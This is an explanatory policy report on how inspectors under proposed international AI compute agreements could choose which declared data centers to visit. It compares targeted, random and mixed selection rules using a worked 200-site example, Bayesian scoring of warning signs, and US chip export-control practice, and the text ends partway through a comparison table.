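# Choosing which AI facilities to inspect: risk-based targeting, random selection and mixed designs

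## Why inspectors must choose among AI facilities

International agreements to limit AI computing power are so far only proposals, and most of them rely on inspectors. Governments or companies would list the data centers with large numbers of AI chips, and inspectors would visit to check that the list is accurate and that nobody is using the chips in ways the agreement forbids. If inspectors can make fewer visits in a year than there are sites on the list, they need a rule for choosing. They can visit sites that show warning signs, pick sites at random, or combine the two. The choice affects how many violations they find and where a government that wants to cheat will do so.

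### What an inspector would check

A declared site is an AI data center that its operator or government has listed under an agreement. Which sites must be listed depends on the agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets a low threshold. This detailed draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favors halting the development of superhuman AI, would require every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a declared facility. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each government would submit a register of the chips in these clusters within 120 days of the agreement's start and update it at least every 90 days. The register would give the chips' location, type, quantity, connections and, where available, serial numbers.

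An inspector can compare the racks with the register to check the number of chips, their models and how they are wired together. None of this needs new technology. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think inspectors could begin at once by counting chips and installing security cameras, mainly to make sure declared chips stay where they are.

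Checking what the chips are doing is harder. The draft treaty bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations (the arithmetic steps in training) and requires approval for runs above 10<sup>22</sup>. A person walking past a rack cannot tell whether it is training a new model or answering questions with an old one. Scher and colleagues therefore also propose measuring power, heat and network traffic, and re-running declared workloads to check whether the operator described them truthfully. A visit can still miss a violation, and the detection probability is the chance that a visit to a violating site finds it.

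### Why visits run short

Part of the shortage is in labor. According to *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, the world already has millions of AI chips. One detailed pass through a single data center might be a substantial task, the report says, and fully inspecting every chip at a rapid pace would be infeasible. Recruiting inspectors will also be difficult. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, puts the pay of nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at the leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

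Politics also limits how many inspections a country will accept. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley (2026) notes in *Proving the Negative* that neither number came from seismology. Each reflected how much uncertainty a government would accept, given that a visit reassures the inspecting side but also gives it a chance to spy. The talks failed to produce a comprehensive ban, and that year's treaty left out underground tests. Harack and colleagues are more hopeful about data centers, where an inspector relying on human senses would see little beyond the building layout, the hardware and its connections, which are what the inspector is there to see. That may hold for a commercial site, but a military that regards its chips as part of its strength may not want foreigners to know even where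 they are.

The inspection quota is the number of site visits a year that an agreement allows, or that its inspectorate has the resources to make. The quota does not have to be tight. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear facilities, carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, an average of more than two per facility. Scher and colleagues want continuous monitoring at every declared site, and would require governments to gather their chips into so few places that inspectors could monitor them all and would not have to choose.

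But the list will probably be long. A single modern server rack can exceed the 16-chip limit. Scher and Thiergart also expect that a government evading a ban would spread its training over several smaller data centers of, say, 5,000 chips each, so inspectors may have to watch relatively small sites too. Cameras and power meters reduce the need for visits but don't remove it, since somebody must check that the equipment is still working and reporting accurately, and decide where to check first.

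### Agreements and proposals in late 2026

As of early December 2026, no international agreement in force provides for inspectors to visit AI data centers. In September, the United States and China agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026) and a dialogue about risks and benefits (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). In November, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, though neither side explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

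In the United States, six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on September 29 that calls for internal controls and outside auditors. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) found no stated consequences for a company that ignores it. An auditor hired by a company to examine its controls also differs from a foreign inspector with a right of entry.

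The proposals go much further. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them, published between 2024 and 2025, and finds on-site inspectors in seven. Six include challenge inspections, the treaty term for for-cause inspections, which someone requests because of a specific suspicion, outside any routine selection. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 verification and control mechanisms by readiness and puts physical inspection in the top class, "currently deployable", while the chip-based methods that would most benefit a treaty still need research. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by American, Chinese and other researchers, concludes that finding arrangements both countries could accept will take more research and testing.

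On how to pick the sites, the proposals have little to offer:

- Scher and colleagues would vary the monitoring of declared sites according to how likely each is to run AI work and how sensitive it is for national security. They cap challenge inspections at 20 a year in any one country and require credible information and the joint consent of the United States and China. Their articles on declaration, monitoring and inspection contain no rule for deciding which declared sites get a routine visit from a person.
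- Harack and colleagues see three uses for physical visits: an initial check of all the hardware in a data center, re-inspection of small portions of it after maintenance or on request, and random inspection. They refer to earlier calculations of how many inspectors it would take to catch a violation with a given probability. Their discussion of inspectors leaves open which sites should go into the draw and with what chances.
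- Andersson Sundén and colleagues would send inspectors after anomalies, at a government's request, or on routine visits to "top-tier facilities". This is targeting in outline, with no lottery and no probabilities attached.
- Daley's hypothetical US–China agreement has a joint secretariat that asks for access when the evidence suggests a breach. A site that never looks suspicious would never receive a visit.

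The closest thing to a stated sampling rule applies to projects rather than sites. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) want AI companies to publish how they divide their computing power between uses and to describe about 30 projects, sampled at random in proportion to the computing power each one uses. The same method could easily be applied to data centers, with larger sites more likely to be selected, but Dean and Larsen do not propose that.

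The lack of a selection rule is understandable, because most of this work is about whether an AI agreement could be verified at all, and the rule looks like a detail for an annex. Governments have negotiated such a rule before, for chemical weapons inspections, and it combines targeting with random selection.

### Sites that nobody declared

Inspectors can only select facilities that are on their list. If a government builds a secret data center and leaves it off, that data center has no chance of being selected under any rule. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) therefore separate the task of verifying that declared uses of computing power comply with the rules from the task of establishing that there are no undeclared uses, in either known or hidden data centers.

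Declared sites are easier to verify because a declaration is a definite claim about a particular building. Showing that no undeclared sites exist is much harder. For this, Harack and colleagues look to parallel efforts such as intelligence gathering, which serve "both to discover and to deter" evasion. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites reliably detect facilities drawing more than 10 megawatts (roughly 10,000 H100s) but may miss smaller ones. They also cite the research group Epoch AI, which used public sources to locate facilities holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI was looking only for large, visible sites, so the other 85% are not all hidden, but the figure gives some idea of how much a map based on public sources can leave out.

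Visits to declared sites help a little with finding hidden ones. If the register lists 10,000 chips and the inspector counts 9,000, the other 1,000 are somewhere else. Counting can't detect chips that were never registered, so for those the agreement depends on tracking production, whistleblowers and for-cause inspections of suspected sites.

### Three selection rules and a worked example

Suppose an agreement covers 200 declared sites and its inspectors can make 20 visits a year, at most one to each site. A visit to a violating site finds the violation with probability 0.8, called the detection probability. A visit to a compliant site never raises a false alarm. Each site has a risk score, a number that ranks or estimates how likely it is to be in violation, given the available information. Twenty sites are flagged, meaning that one or more warning signs, such as unexplained power use, have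 raised their risk scores.

| Group | Sites | Chance of violation at each site | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 20 | 10% | 2.0 |
| Not flagged | 180 | 0.5% | 0.9 |
| All declared sites | 200 | 1.45% on average | 2.9 |

These figures are invented for illustration. The agreement does not exist, so there is no data on how often AI data centers would break it. The example also makes the optimistic assumption that the risk scores are accurate.

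Each selection rule gives every site an inspection probability, the chance before the draw that inspectors will visit it in a given year. Uniform random selection gives all sites the same probability, which is 10% for 20 visits among 200 sites. A violation at any site would then have an 8% chance of discovery in a year (0.1 × 0.8). Targeted selection gives sites with higher risk scores a higher inspection probability. In its extreme form, all 20 visits go to the 20 flagged sites, so their inspection probability is 100% and that of the other 180 is zero. A mixed design combines targeting with a random floor, a minimum inspection probability for every declared site whatever its score.

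### Finding, deterring and measuring

Which of these rules is best depends on what the inspections are for, and there are at least three candidates.

Inspectors may want to find as many existing violations as possible. The number they can expect to find in a year is the sum, over all sites, of the probability of a violation multiplied by the probabilities of inspection and detection. A flagged site in the example is 20 times as likely to be in violation as an unflagged one, so a visit there adds 20 times as much to the expected total. If this were the inspectors' only aim, the case for targeting flagged sites would be very strong.

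Governments may care more about deterring violations, in which case the chance of detection at each site matters more than the total. Someone deciding whether to cheat at a site compares that chance with the violation value, which is what they would gain by cheating there undetected. An adaptive violator, one who estimates the inspection probabilities before choosing where to cheat, will look for a site that combines a high value with a low risk. Under extreme targeting, such a violator would probably look first at the 180 unflagged sites. Deterrence is also hard to judge from inspection results, because finding no violations could mean either that the inspectorate deterred everyone or that it inspected the wrong sites.

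The third aim is to measure how common violations are, which governments need to know to decide whether the agreement is working. Extreme targeting gives a misleading estimate. If inspectors visited only the 20 flagged sites and corrected for the one violation in five that they miss, they would on average estimate a violation rate of 10%, while the true average across all 200 sites is 1.45%. They would also learn nothing about the other 180 sites. To get a sound estimate for the whole list, inspectors must give every site a known, nonzero chance of a visit. The chances need not be equal, because inspectors can correct for unequal ones afterwards.

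Twenty visits are few for this purpose, even if inspectors choose sites uniformly at random. In the example, they would find no violation in about 79% of years, and at the usual 95% confidence level, 20 clean visits are compatible with about one site in six being in violation.

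## Scoring declared sites from warning signs

The worked example assumed a 10% chance of violation at each of the 20 flagged sites and a 0.5% chance at each of the others. A real inspectorate would have to estimate these risks from indirect and sometimes planted information. It would probably look at four kinds of warning sign: intelligence tips, links to a military, unusual power use, and discrepancies in a site's past declarations. All four also occur at sites that obey the rules.

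### How far one sign should move a score

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence comes in, is easiest to use with odds. The prior odds are the chance that a site is in violation divided by the chance that it is not, before anyone considers the sign. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the sign at a violating site divided by the probability of seeing it at a compliant one. Multiplying the two gives the new odds:

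new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A site with a 1% prior chance of violation has odds of 1 to 99. If it shows a sign that is ten times more likely at violating sites than at compliant ones, the odds become 10 to 99, which is a probability of 10/109, or about 9%. That is lower than most people expect, because compliant sites far outnumber violating ones. Among 1,000 such sites, 10 are in violation. If the sign appears at half of the violating sites and 5% of the compliant ones, it appears at 5 violating sites and about 50 compliant ones. If inspectors visited all 55, about ten of every eleven visits would be to compliant sites.

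The flags in the worked example are slightly weaker than this. Two of the 2.9 expected violations are at flagged sites, so a violating site has a 69% chance of carrying a flag. A compliant site has a 9% chance, since 18 of the 197.1 expected compliant sites carry one. The likelihood ratio is about 7.6, so a flag raises the probability of a violation from the average prior of 1.45% to 10%. A missing flag is about a third as likely at a violating site as at a compliant one, so it lowers the probability from 1.45% to 0.5%.

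Nobody has measured these frequencies for AI data centers, so the likelihood ratios have to come from judgment. That judgment depends mostly on what else could produce the sign and who could fake or suppress it.

### Intelligence tips

A tip may be an intercepted message, a report from an agent, or a report from an engineer who tells inspectors that colleagues are running an undeclared training job. Tips can reveal things that cameras cannot, such as the purpose of a job or a second set of logs.

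Tips can also be wrong for ordinary reasons. An engineer may have seen a very large job without knowing it had approval. A dismissed employee may want revenge, and an intelligence agency may be passing on something that was true a year ago.

There is little evidence on how often this happens. Baker and colleagues describe six ways to verify an AI agreement, three of which depend on people: whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. All three have precedents and need no new technology, but Baker and colleagues rate their effectiveness as "unclear". Whistleblowing depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. Interviews depend on how well those people can lie. Third parties have trouble checking what an intelligence agency tells them.

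The best record of paid tips comes from finance. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that result from their information. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2016 case in which three insiders exposed the misuse of customer funds at Merrill Lynch, leading to a $415 million settlement and $83 million in awards. Insider tips can therefore be very valuable, but one successful case doesn't show how many other tips were false, and an engineer at a state-run data center could not count on the same legal protection.

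A government that wants to cheat can keep the group of insiders small or stop them from contacting inspectors. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular in-person interviews as a partial answer. Where a government controls its staff tightly, inspectors can infer almost nothing from a lack of tips.

Rival governments can also manipulate tips, by inventing them or by passing on true ones about only one country. Even a modest risk of invention makes a tip much weaker evidence. If an honest source would accuse half of all violating sites and 5% of compliant ones, its accusations have a likelihood ratio of 10. But if there is a one-in-five chance that the source is a fabricator who accuses half of all sites regardless of what they do, a compliant site's chance of being accused rises from 5% to 14%, and the likelihood ratio drops to 3.6. An accusation then raises a 1% prior probability of violation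 to about 3.5% instead of 9%.

Inspectors have reason to give more weight to tips with details they can check. If a tip says that 2,000 chips arrived in March, they can compare it with the register and shipping records, but "They are cheating in building 4" is hard to test from outside. A skilled fabricator will supply details too, but false details are easier to expose than a vague accusation.

### Military links

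Inspectors may learn that an army owns a data center, rents computing power there, or shares staff with the operator. Governments already treat such links as a reason for caution. US export rules let some foreign data center operators qualify in advance to receive advanced chips. According to an August 2026 copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile, a website that republishes trade rules, these operators must have no ties to military or military-intelligence users. The same applies to their parent companies, subsidiaries, and personnel in their professional capacities.

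That rule is about whom to trust with chips, and it does not show that military-linked sites break training limits more often. Armed forces use computing power for payroll, logistics and weather forecasts, often on commercial clouds shared with civilian customers. If nine in ten of a country's compliant data centers have some military customer, the likelihood ratio of a military link can't exceed about 1.1, even if every violating site has one. A narrower sign, such as a military unit's exclusive use of one building, could be more informative because fewer compliant sites would show it.

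Links are also easy to miss. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research group estimates the size of data centers from public sources, notes that even a perfect analysis of a building may not reveal who uses the site. AI companies rent computing power from cloud providers, and the arrangements for a particular site are often secret. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a guide for US policymakers, says that automated searches of corporate filings can uncover concealed owners. These searches work for screening before a sale but not for continuous monitoring afterwards.

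A government can hide a link to its defense ministry at little expense by renting through a private intermediary. A rival can exaggerate such a link and seldom needs to invent one, since most large technology companies probably have some tie to a defense ministry. Of the four signs, this looks like the weakest evidence of a violation, but it also matters because it bears on what a violator would gain.

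### Anomalous power use

Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so a data center that computes more than it declares should draw more power and need more cooling. This is the easiest of the four signs to measure. But much of what outsiders measure is capacity. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) defines a facility's electrical capacity as the most power its infrastructure can deliver, including power for cooling, and distinguishes this from the load at any given time. A site has the same rooftop equipment whether it runs a quarter of its chips or all of them.

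Epoch AI uses satellite images to estimate the maximum power available to a facility's computing equipment. It identifies the type of cooling equipment, counts the units and fans, and estimates how much heat each unit can remove. It then multiplies that figure by the number of units and divides by an overhead factor, because lighting and power supplies also give off heat.

Estimating a facility's power from its cooling equipment can work very well. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Where it had another reference value, such as a power estimate based on the number of chips, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of that value. Those results probably overstate the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI had adjusted the model using the same reference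 data. More generally, Epoch AI estimates that the true power is within a factor of 1.4 of the calculated figure about 80% of the time. Product specifications suggest that errors in cooling capacity could reach a factor of 2.

A factor of 1.4 is a large error when choosing which sites to inspect. If it applied to all 200 sites in the worked example, measurement error alone would put the estimates for about 40 sites off by more than that factor, and inspectors can visit only half that many. An error of this size would also hide a lot of cheating. By the rough conversion of 10 megawatts for 10,000 H100s, a secret cluster of 5,000 chips would add only 5 megawatts to a 100-megawatt site.

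Errors at individual sites can be even larger. When Epoch AI first analyzed Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. The method doesn't cover standard Amazon buildings, which can house tens of thousands of chips, because they have no obvious cooling fans outside.

Having more sources helps inspectors estimate a site's power. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six separate figures for power per building, some from company reports and some from its own models. They ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147. Inspectors would have fewer figures to compare in a country that publishes no permits and where companies say little.

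Satellite images show construction better than operation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examined xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis. Estimates of the site's power based on its cooling equipment ranged from about 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published expectation of 300. Once a site is running, little changes outside except the vehicles in the parking lot, which show only that staff are probably there.

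Thermal images come closer to showing what inspectors want to know, because running equipment gives off heat. SatVu, a company that sells thermal images from space, published one of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, with a resolution of 3.5 meters, that shows cooling systems and substations at work. Such an image can indicate that a facility is busy, but computing other than AI, such as bitcoin mining, also gives off heat. Estimating a facility's power use in megawatts from the image requires a further model.

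Coarser temperature data look less promising. One study of NASA satellite measurements from 2004 to 2024 reported that the land surface warmed by about 2°C on average when a data center opened. The blogger Masley disputes that the effect is real. Even if it is, an inspector could not use an average over many sites to tell whether one of them was running 20% above its declared load.

**Grid data.** A meter at the grid connection measures a site's load directly, and a long record could show that the site uses far more electricity than its declared work should need. Sudden changes are harder to interpret. *Data Center Load Reductions* (Alalem Albustami, Taha and colleagues, 2026) studies incidents in which data centers abruptly cut their demand by hundreds or even thousands of megawatts. Either a change in workload or a switch to backup power can cause such a drop.

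Alalem Albustami and colleagues show that, in a simplified model where voltage and current have settled, the two causes can produce identical readings at the grid connection. Better meters would not help in that case. During the brief disturbance, the readings may differ, depending on how large the drop is relative to measurement noise, how long the grid takes to clear the fault, and how fast the recorder samples. When grid readings are insufficient, they propose adding data on the facility's workload. A utility can reasonably ask its customer for that data, but an inspector would be relying on records from the operator under suspicion unless the agreement provided for independent sensors.

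Inspectors would still have to turn good readings into an estimate of computation. Wasil and colleagues think energy data could give a reasonable approximation of the number of operations a site has performed, but that it may be too coarse to detect anything except large violations. Baker and colleagues list as unsolved the problem of predicting how much power a site should draw, given its AI workload and a description of its hardware. Without good predictions, inspectors can't easily tell which readings are anomalous. A banned training run that replaces a permitted one on the same chips may also hardly change the site's total energy use.

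An unusual power reading can have many innocent causes. Hot weather raises cooling demand, operators test their generators, and new racks draw power before their owner has updated the register. A violator can run filler work on idle chips so that the load is always high and a secret job makes no visible difference. A site can also generate its own electricity, which doesn't pass through the grid meter. Rival states have less room to manipulate power readings, since they can't easily change another country's consumption, but they can still choose which images to publish.

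### Past discrepancies

A discrepancy is a mismatch between what a site declared and what someone else observed, such as a chip count that differs from the register or a building that doesn't match its permit. Discrepancies are easier for a third party to check than tips, because the declaration and the observation are usually both on record.

At Colossus, for example, xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial photographs in April 2025 showed 35, according to the Federation of American Scientists. After residents complained, the company began removing the extra ones. By July it had approval for 15 permanent turbines, and an image from October showed 12. The photographs exposed a real discrepancy with the turbine permits, but it had no bearing on what the chips were doing.

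Other mismatches are harder to interpret. In April 2025 Khazna, a data center company in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures of its Ajman site were complete. Images from earlier that month showed parts of the foundations still missing, and the visible metalwork was only nearing completion in August. The announcement may have been marketing, or the company may have meant something else by "steel structures". A treaty with loose definitions would produce many disputes like this between people acting in good faith.

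Operators replace broken chips all the time, while governments might update the register only every few months, so even an honestly kept register would often differ from the chips in the racks by a few units. The observer may also be wrong. An inspectorate that had trusted the 1.5-gigawatt estimate for Fairwater could have accused Microsoft of hiding most of the site. Some mismatches also don't point to a particular site. Wasil and colleagues would check customs data for a surge in a country's chip imports beyond what its declared sites need, but such a surge suggests only that there is a violation somewhere in that country.

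No one knows how well past discrepancies at AI sites predict new violations. A large unexplained shortage of chips should surely count for more than a mistyped serial number. Repeated discrepancies matter too, but inspectors have had five chances to find them at a site they have visited five times, so the score should use discrepancies per visit instead of the total.

Operators can keep their records clean by declaring as little as possible, because a vague declaration is hard to contradict. They can also file so many trivial corrections that a serious one escapes notice. A rival government can't alter the record, but it can push inspectors to examine one country's declarations more closely than another's, and closer examination will turn up more errors.

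### Combining signs

If two signs are independent, inspectors can multiply the prior odds of a violation by both likelihood ratios. The signs are independent if seeing one doesn't change the probability of seeing the other, both among sites in violation and among compliant sites. Two such signs, each with a likelihood ratio of 10, would raise a 1% prior probability to odds of 100 to 99, or about 50%.

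Suppose that one intelligence agency reports a secret training run, a second reports the same run a week later, and both heard about it from the same engineer. The second report would have arrived whether or not the engineer was right, so it adds no evidence, and the correct probability is still 9%. An analyst who multiplied the odds by both ratios would get 50%. The second ratio should be calculated only for sites where the first sign has already appeared, by dividing the probability of the second sign at a violating site by its probability at a compliant one.

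| What the second sign is | Ratio it adds | Chance of violation, from a 1% prior |
|---|---|---|
| No second sign | – | 9% |
| A repeat of the first from the same source | 1 | 9% |
| A sign that partly depends on the same source | 2 | 17% |
| An independent sign | 10 | 50% |

This mistake can send inspectors to the wrong site. Suppose another site with the same prior has a single sign with a likelihood ratio of 30, giving it a 23% chance of violation. Inspectors would choose the double-counted site because its chance appears to be 50%, when it is actually 9%. With a detection probability of 0.8, their visit has a 7% chance of finding a violation, compared with 19% at the other site.

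Warning signs can share a cause even when nobody has copied information from anybody else. When an operator adds several thousand chips, its power use goes up and its last declaration goes out of date, so an honest expansion would set off two of the four signs together. Tips and military links are also related, because intelligence agencies watch military sites more closely than commercial ones and so hear more rumors about them.

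A new inspectorate won't have enough data to estimate all these relations properly. A cruder method is to group the signs by origin and count only the strongest in each group. This understates the evidence when two signs are partly independent, but the error is smaller than the difference between 9% and 50%.

### Suspicion and violation value

A military link may be weak evidence that a site is breaking the rules but still a useful guide to how much a violation there would matter. The violation value, or the gain from cheating at the site undetected, depends on the number of chips, how well they are connected, and what the user would do with the result. A secret training run for a weapons program may be worth far more to a government than the same run at an advertising company.

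Suppose one site has a 10% chance of violation, and cheating there would be worth 1 unit to the violator. Another site looks clean, with a 0.5% chance of violation, but cheating there would be worth 50 units. Inspectors should visit the first site if they want to find as many violations as possible, and the second if they care about the expected size of the violation, which is 0.1 units at the first site and 0.25 at the second. Scoring both sites as "high risk" would hide the choice between these two goals.

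Scoring suspicion and value separately also makes it easier to learn from visits. When inspectors visit a site because it looks suspicious and find nothing, that is some evidence against their suspicion. If they went because the site was valuable, they should have expected a clean result, and it gives them no reason to think the site less valuable.

The two quantities are related, though, because a larger gain gives a government a stronger motive to cheat. Inspectors could reasonably start with a higher prior for such sites. If they do, they should record it as a judgment about motive and not also treat the military link as further evidence. Otherwise they would count the same fact twice, as with the engineer's report.

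### How US officials choose which chip exports to check

The nearest existing practice is the enforcement of US controls on AI chip exports. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs end-use checks to verify that a buyer is genuine, or that exported goods are where they should be and are being used for the declared purpose. BIS staff look for candidates in license applications and export records, then check some buyers before granting a license and some goods after delivery. The State Department's Blue Lantern program, which Wasil and colleagues suggest as a model for AI hardware, does the same for arms exports and also checks some exports after licensing but before shipment.

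Avellar attributes BIS's difficulties mainly to a relatively small budget and outdated technology. The administration has requested $450 million for the agency for fiscal 2027, but Avellar thinks this would not fully close the gap even if Congress granted it. Because visits are expensive and labor-intensive, Avellar would reserve them for high-risk exports and use cheaper methods to find leads, which is targeted selection under a tight quota. One cheaper method is a video walkthrough, but an operator could stage it or use AI to fake the footage.

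The most developed idea is to check a chip's location by timing how long it takes to reply to a message from a server in a known place. Signals in optical fiber cover about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometers of the server. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't make it faster than light allows, so a chip in China can't pass for one next to a server in Texas. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report by Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen, recommends such a system, with physical inspections to follow up its leads. The report also argues that the shortcomings of location checks have received too little attention.

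Location checks would also help verify a treaty's register. They could reveal a discrepancy when a chip has left its declared site, without relying on the operator's word. They can't show whether chips that stay in place are doing forbidden work.

US experience with chip export controls provides no likelihood ratios for scoring declared sites. CSET considers it indisputable that chips are reaching unauthorized countries, but the volume is unknown. Officials therefore have no firm prior for how common diversion is, and they can't tell what share of diverted chips their checks catch.

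### What the November 2026 rule adds

Until recently, BIS also had limited information about who was using exported chips remotely. In 2009 and again in 2014, the agency said that its export regulations did not cover providing computing power through the cloud. A foreign data center could therefore rent chips to customers in countries that were not allowed to buy them, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* partly addressed the lack of information by requiring license applicants to list remote users in certain countries.

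The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19. It requires a license when an exporter knows that advanced chips will go to a data center that supplies significant computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed used in export law, or about 760 H100s. Data centers that operate as one are counted together toward this threshold.

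For someone scoring sites, the rule should produce three new kinds of information:

- Data centers and chip exporters must investigate their customers, including indirect ownership by companies in the listed countries. This could reveal some of the hidden users that satellite images can't show.
- Data centers that were already supplying such customers must obtain a license by mid-February 2027 if they want to continue, so some of them will have to identify themselves.
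- Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a license as well. US-based companies are exempt if the reporting requirements are met, which creates a record of chips that go there without a license.

The rule also treats suspicion and value separately, though not in those terms. It singles out the five countries because the Commerce Department sees a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion there (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). This is a blunt judgment about likelihood, since it covers every site in a country. BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media use to suggest products and posts, because they pose less of a threat to national security rather than because their operators are more honest.

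None of this information goes to an international inspectorate. It belongs to one government, covers only chips under US jurisdiction, and comes mainly from companies with an interest in what it shows. It also identifies who uses the chips but not what they use them for. A complete customer list would show that a Chinese company rents 5,000 chips in Malaysia, but inspectors would still need to find out whether it was training a model above the limit.

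Companies will also adapt. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider whether to separate the computing power that serves listed-country customers. This is ordinary legal advice, but it illustrates how a published threshold changes the pattern officials are looking for. By early December the rule had been in force for just over two weeks, too short to judge the quality of the reports.

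### When a score is failing

The data behind a site's score can be stale. Recent satellite images are harder for the public to get than old ones, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and Epoch AI warns that permits go out of date when plans change. A score for Colossus that used photographs from April 2025 would still have been based on 35 turbines in October, when 12 were visible. The inspectorate should therefore date each sign by when it was observed, not when it was entered. As a sign ages, its likelihood ratio should move back toward 1, quickly for a power reading and more slowly for ownership. If a site has doubled in size over a year but its score has not changed, the inspectorate has probably stopped updating the score.

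A score may be counting the same evidence more than once if it jumps whenever a story gets into the news, or if several signs arrive within days of each other. The only reliable check is to trace each sign back to whoever made the original observation. This can be difficult even with careful public work. For example, the Federation of American Scientists and Epoch AI both discuss the power use of Colossus, but the Federation's range of 200 to 500 megawatts comes from Epoch AI's calculations, and its report's author had worked on Epoch AI's satellite analysis. A reader could mistake this single estimate for two independent ones.

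**Dependence on one informant.** If inspectors treat three reports from the same person as independent, each with a likelihood ratio of 10, they will raise a 1% prior to 91%. They can test for this by removing one source at a time and recalculating the scores. If a site falls out of the top 20 when one informant's reports are removed, the case for visiting it depends on that informant. If six or seven of the 20 flagged sites drop out together, one person is deciding where about a third of the year's visits go, and a rival government would need to recruit or deceive only that person. The informant's reports may still be true, so inspectors should not simply discard them. Before visiting a site, they could look for evidence the informant had no part in, such as a shipping record or a meter reading.

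## Turning risk scores into inspection probabilities

A site with a 10% chance of violation could get a visit every year, every third year or every tenth, depending on how the inspectorate converts risk scores into inspection probabilities. The conversion rules are easiest to compare if violators do not react to them, so each site's chance of violation stays fixed. This assumption favors targeting, since a real violator may move to a site that inspectors rarely visit.

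### Expected detections

Written as a formula, the number of violations that inspectors can expect to find in a year is:

expected detections = sum over all sites of (inspection probability × violation probability × detection probability)

The sum is correct even if violations at different sites are related, for example because one government ordered several of them.

In the worked example, a visit to a flagged site adds 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 expected detections, and a visit to an unflagged site adds 0.005 × 0.8 = 0.004. Moving one visit from an unflagged site to a flagged one therefore gains 0.076. Every visit moved gains the same amount, because all flagged sites are equally likely to be in violation, so expected detections are highest when all 20 visits go to flagged sites. The same argument works for any list of sites. If inspectors visit one site and skip another that would add more, they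 can swap the two and find more violations on average.

A site's priority depends on its violation probability multiplied by the detection probability, so the site with the highest risk score doesn't always come first. If a site has a 10% chance of violation but its layout lets a visit find only 30% of violations, a visit has a 3% chance of finding one. A site with a 5% chance of violation and the usual detection probability of 80% should come first, because a visit there has a 4% chance of finding one.

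Inspectors can choose at random among sites with tied risk scores. If 30 sites shared the top score, inspectors could draw 20 of them by lot and expect to find as many violations as with any other 20 of the 30.

### Four rules for the same 20 visits

Most rules between a pure lottery and a fixed list start by giving each site a weight. The weights become inspection probabilities as follows:

inspection probability = quota × site's weight ÷ sum of all weights

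For the 200 sites in the example, four rules work out like this:

- **Uniform selection** gives every site the same weight, so the inspection probability is 20/200 = 10%. Expected detections are 0.8 × 0.10 × 2.9 = 0.23.
- **Square-root weighting** uses the square root of the violation probability, which is 0.316 for a flagged site and 0.071 for an unflagged one. The weights add up to 19.05, which gives inspection probabilities of 33.2% and 7.4%. Expected detections are 0.8 × (0.332 × 2.0 + 0.074 × 0.9) = 0.58.
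- **Proportional weighting** uses the violation probability itself. The weights add up to 2.9, and the inspection probabilities are 69.0% and 3.4%. Expected detections are 0.8 × (0.690 × 2.0 + 0.034 × 0.9) = 1.13.
- **Visiting the highest scores** sends all 20 visits to the 20 flagged sites. Expected detections are 0.8 × 2.0 = 1.60.

| Rule | Inspection probability, flagged site | Inspection probability, unflagged site | Average visits to flagged / unflagged sites | Expected detections a year |
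|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 10% | 10% | 2 / 18 | 0.23 |
| Square-root | 33.2% | 7.4% | 6.6 / 13.4 | 0.58 |
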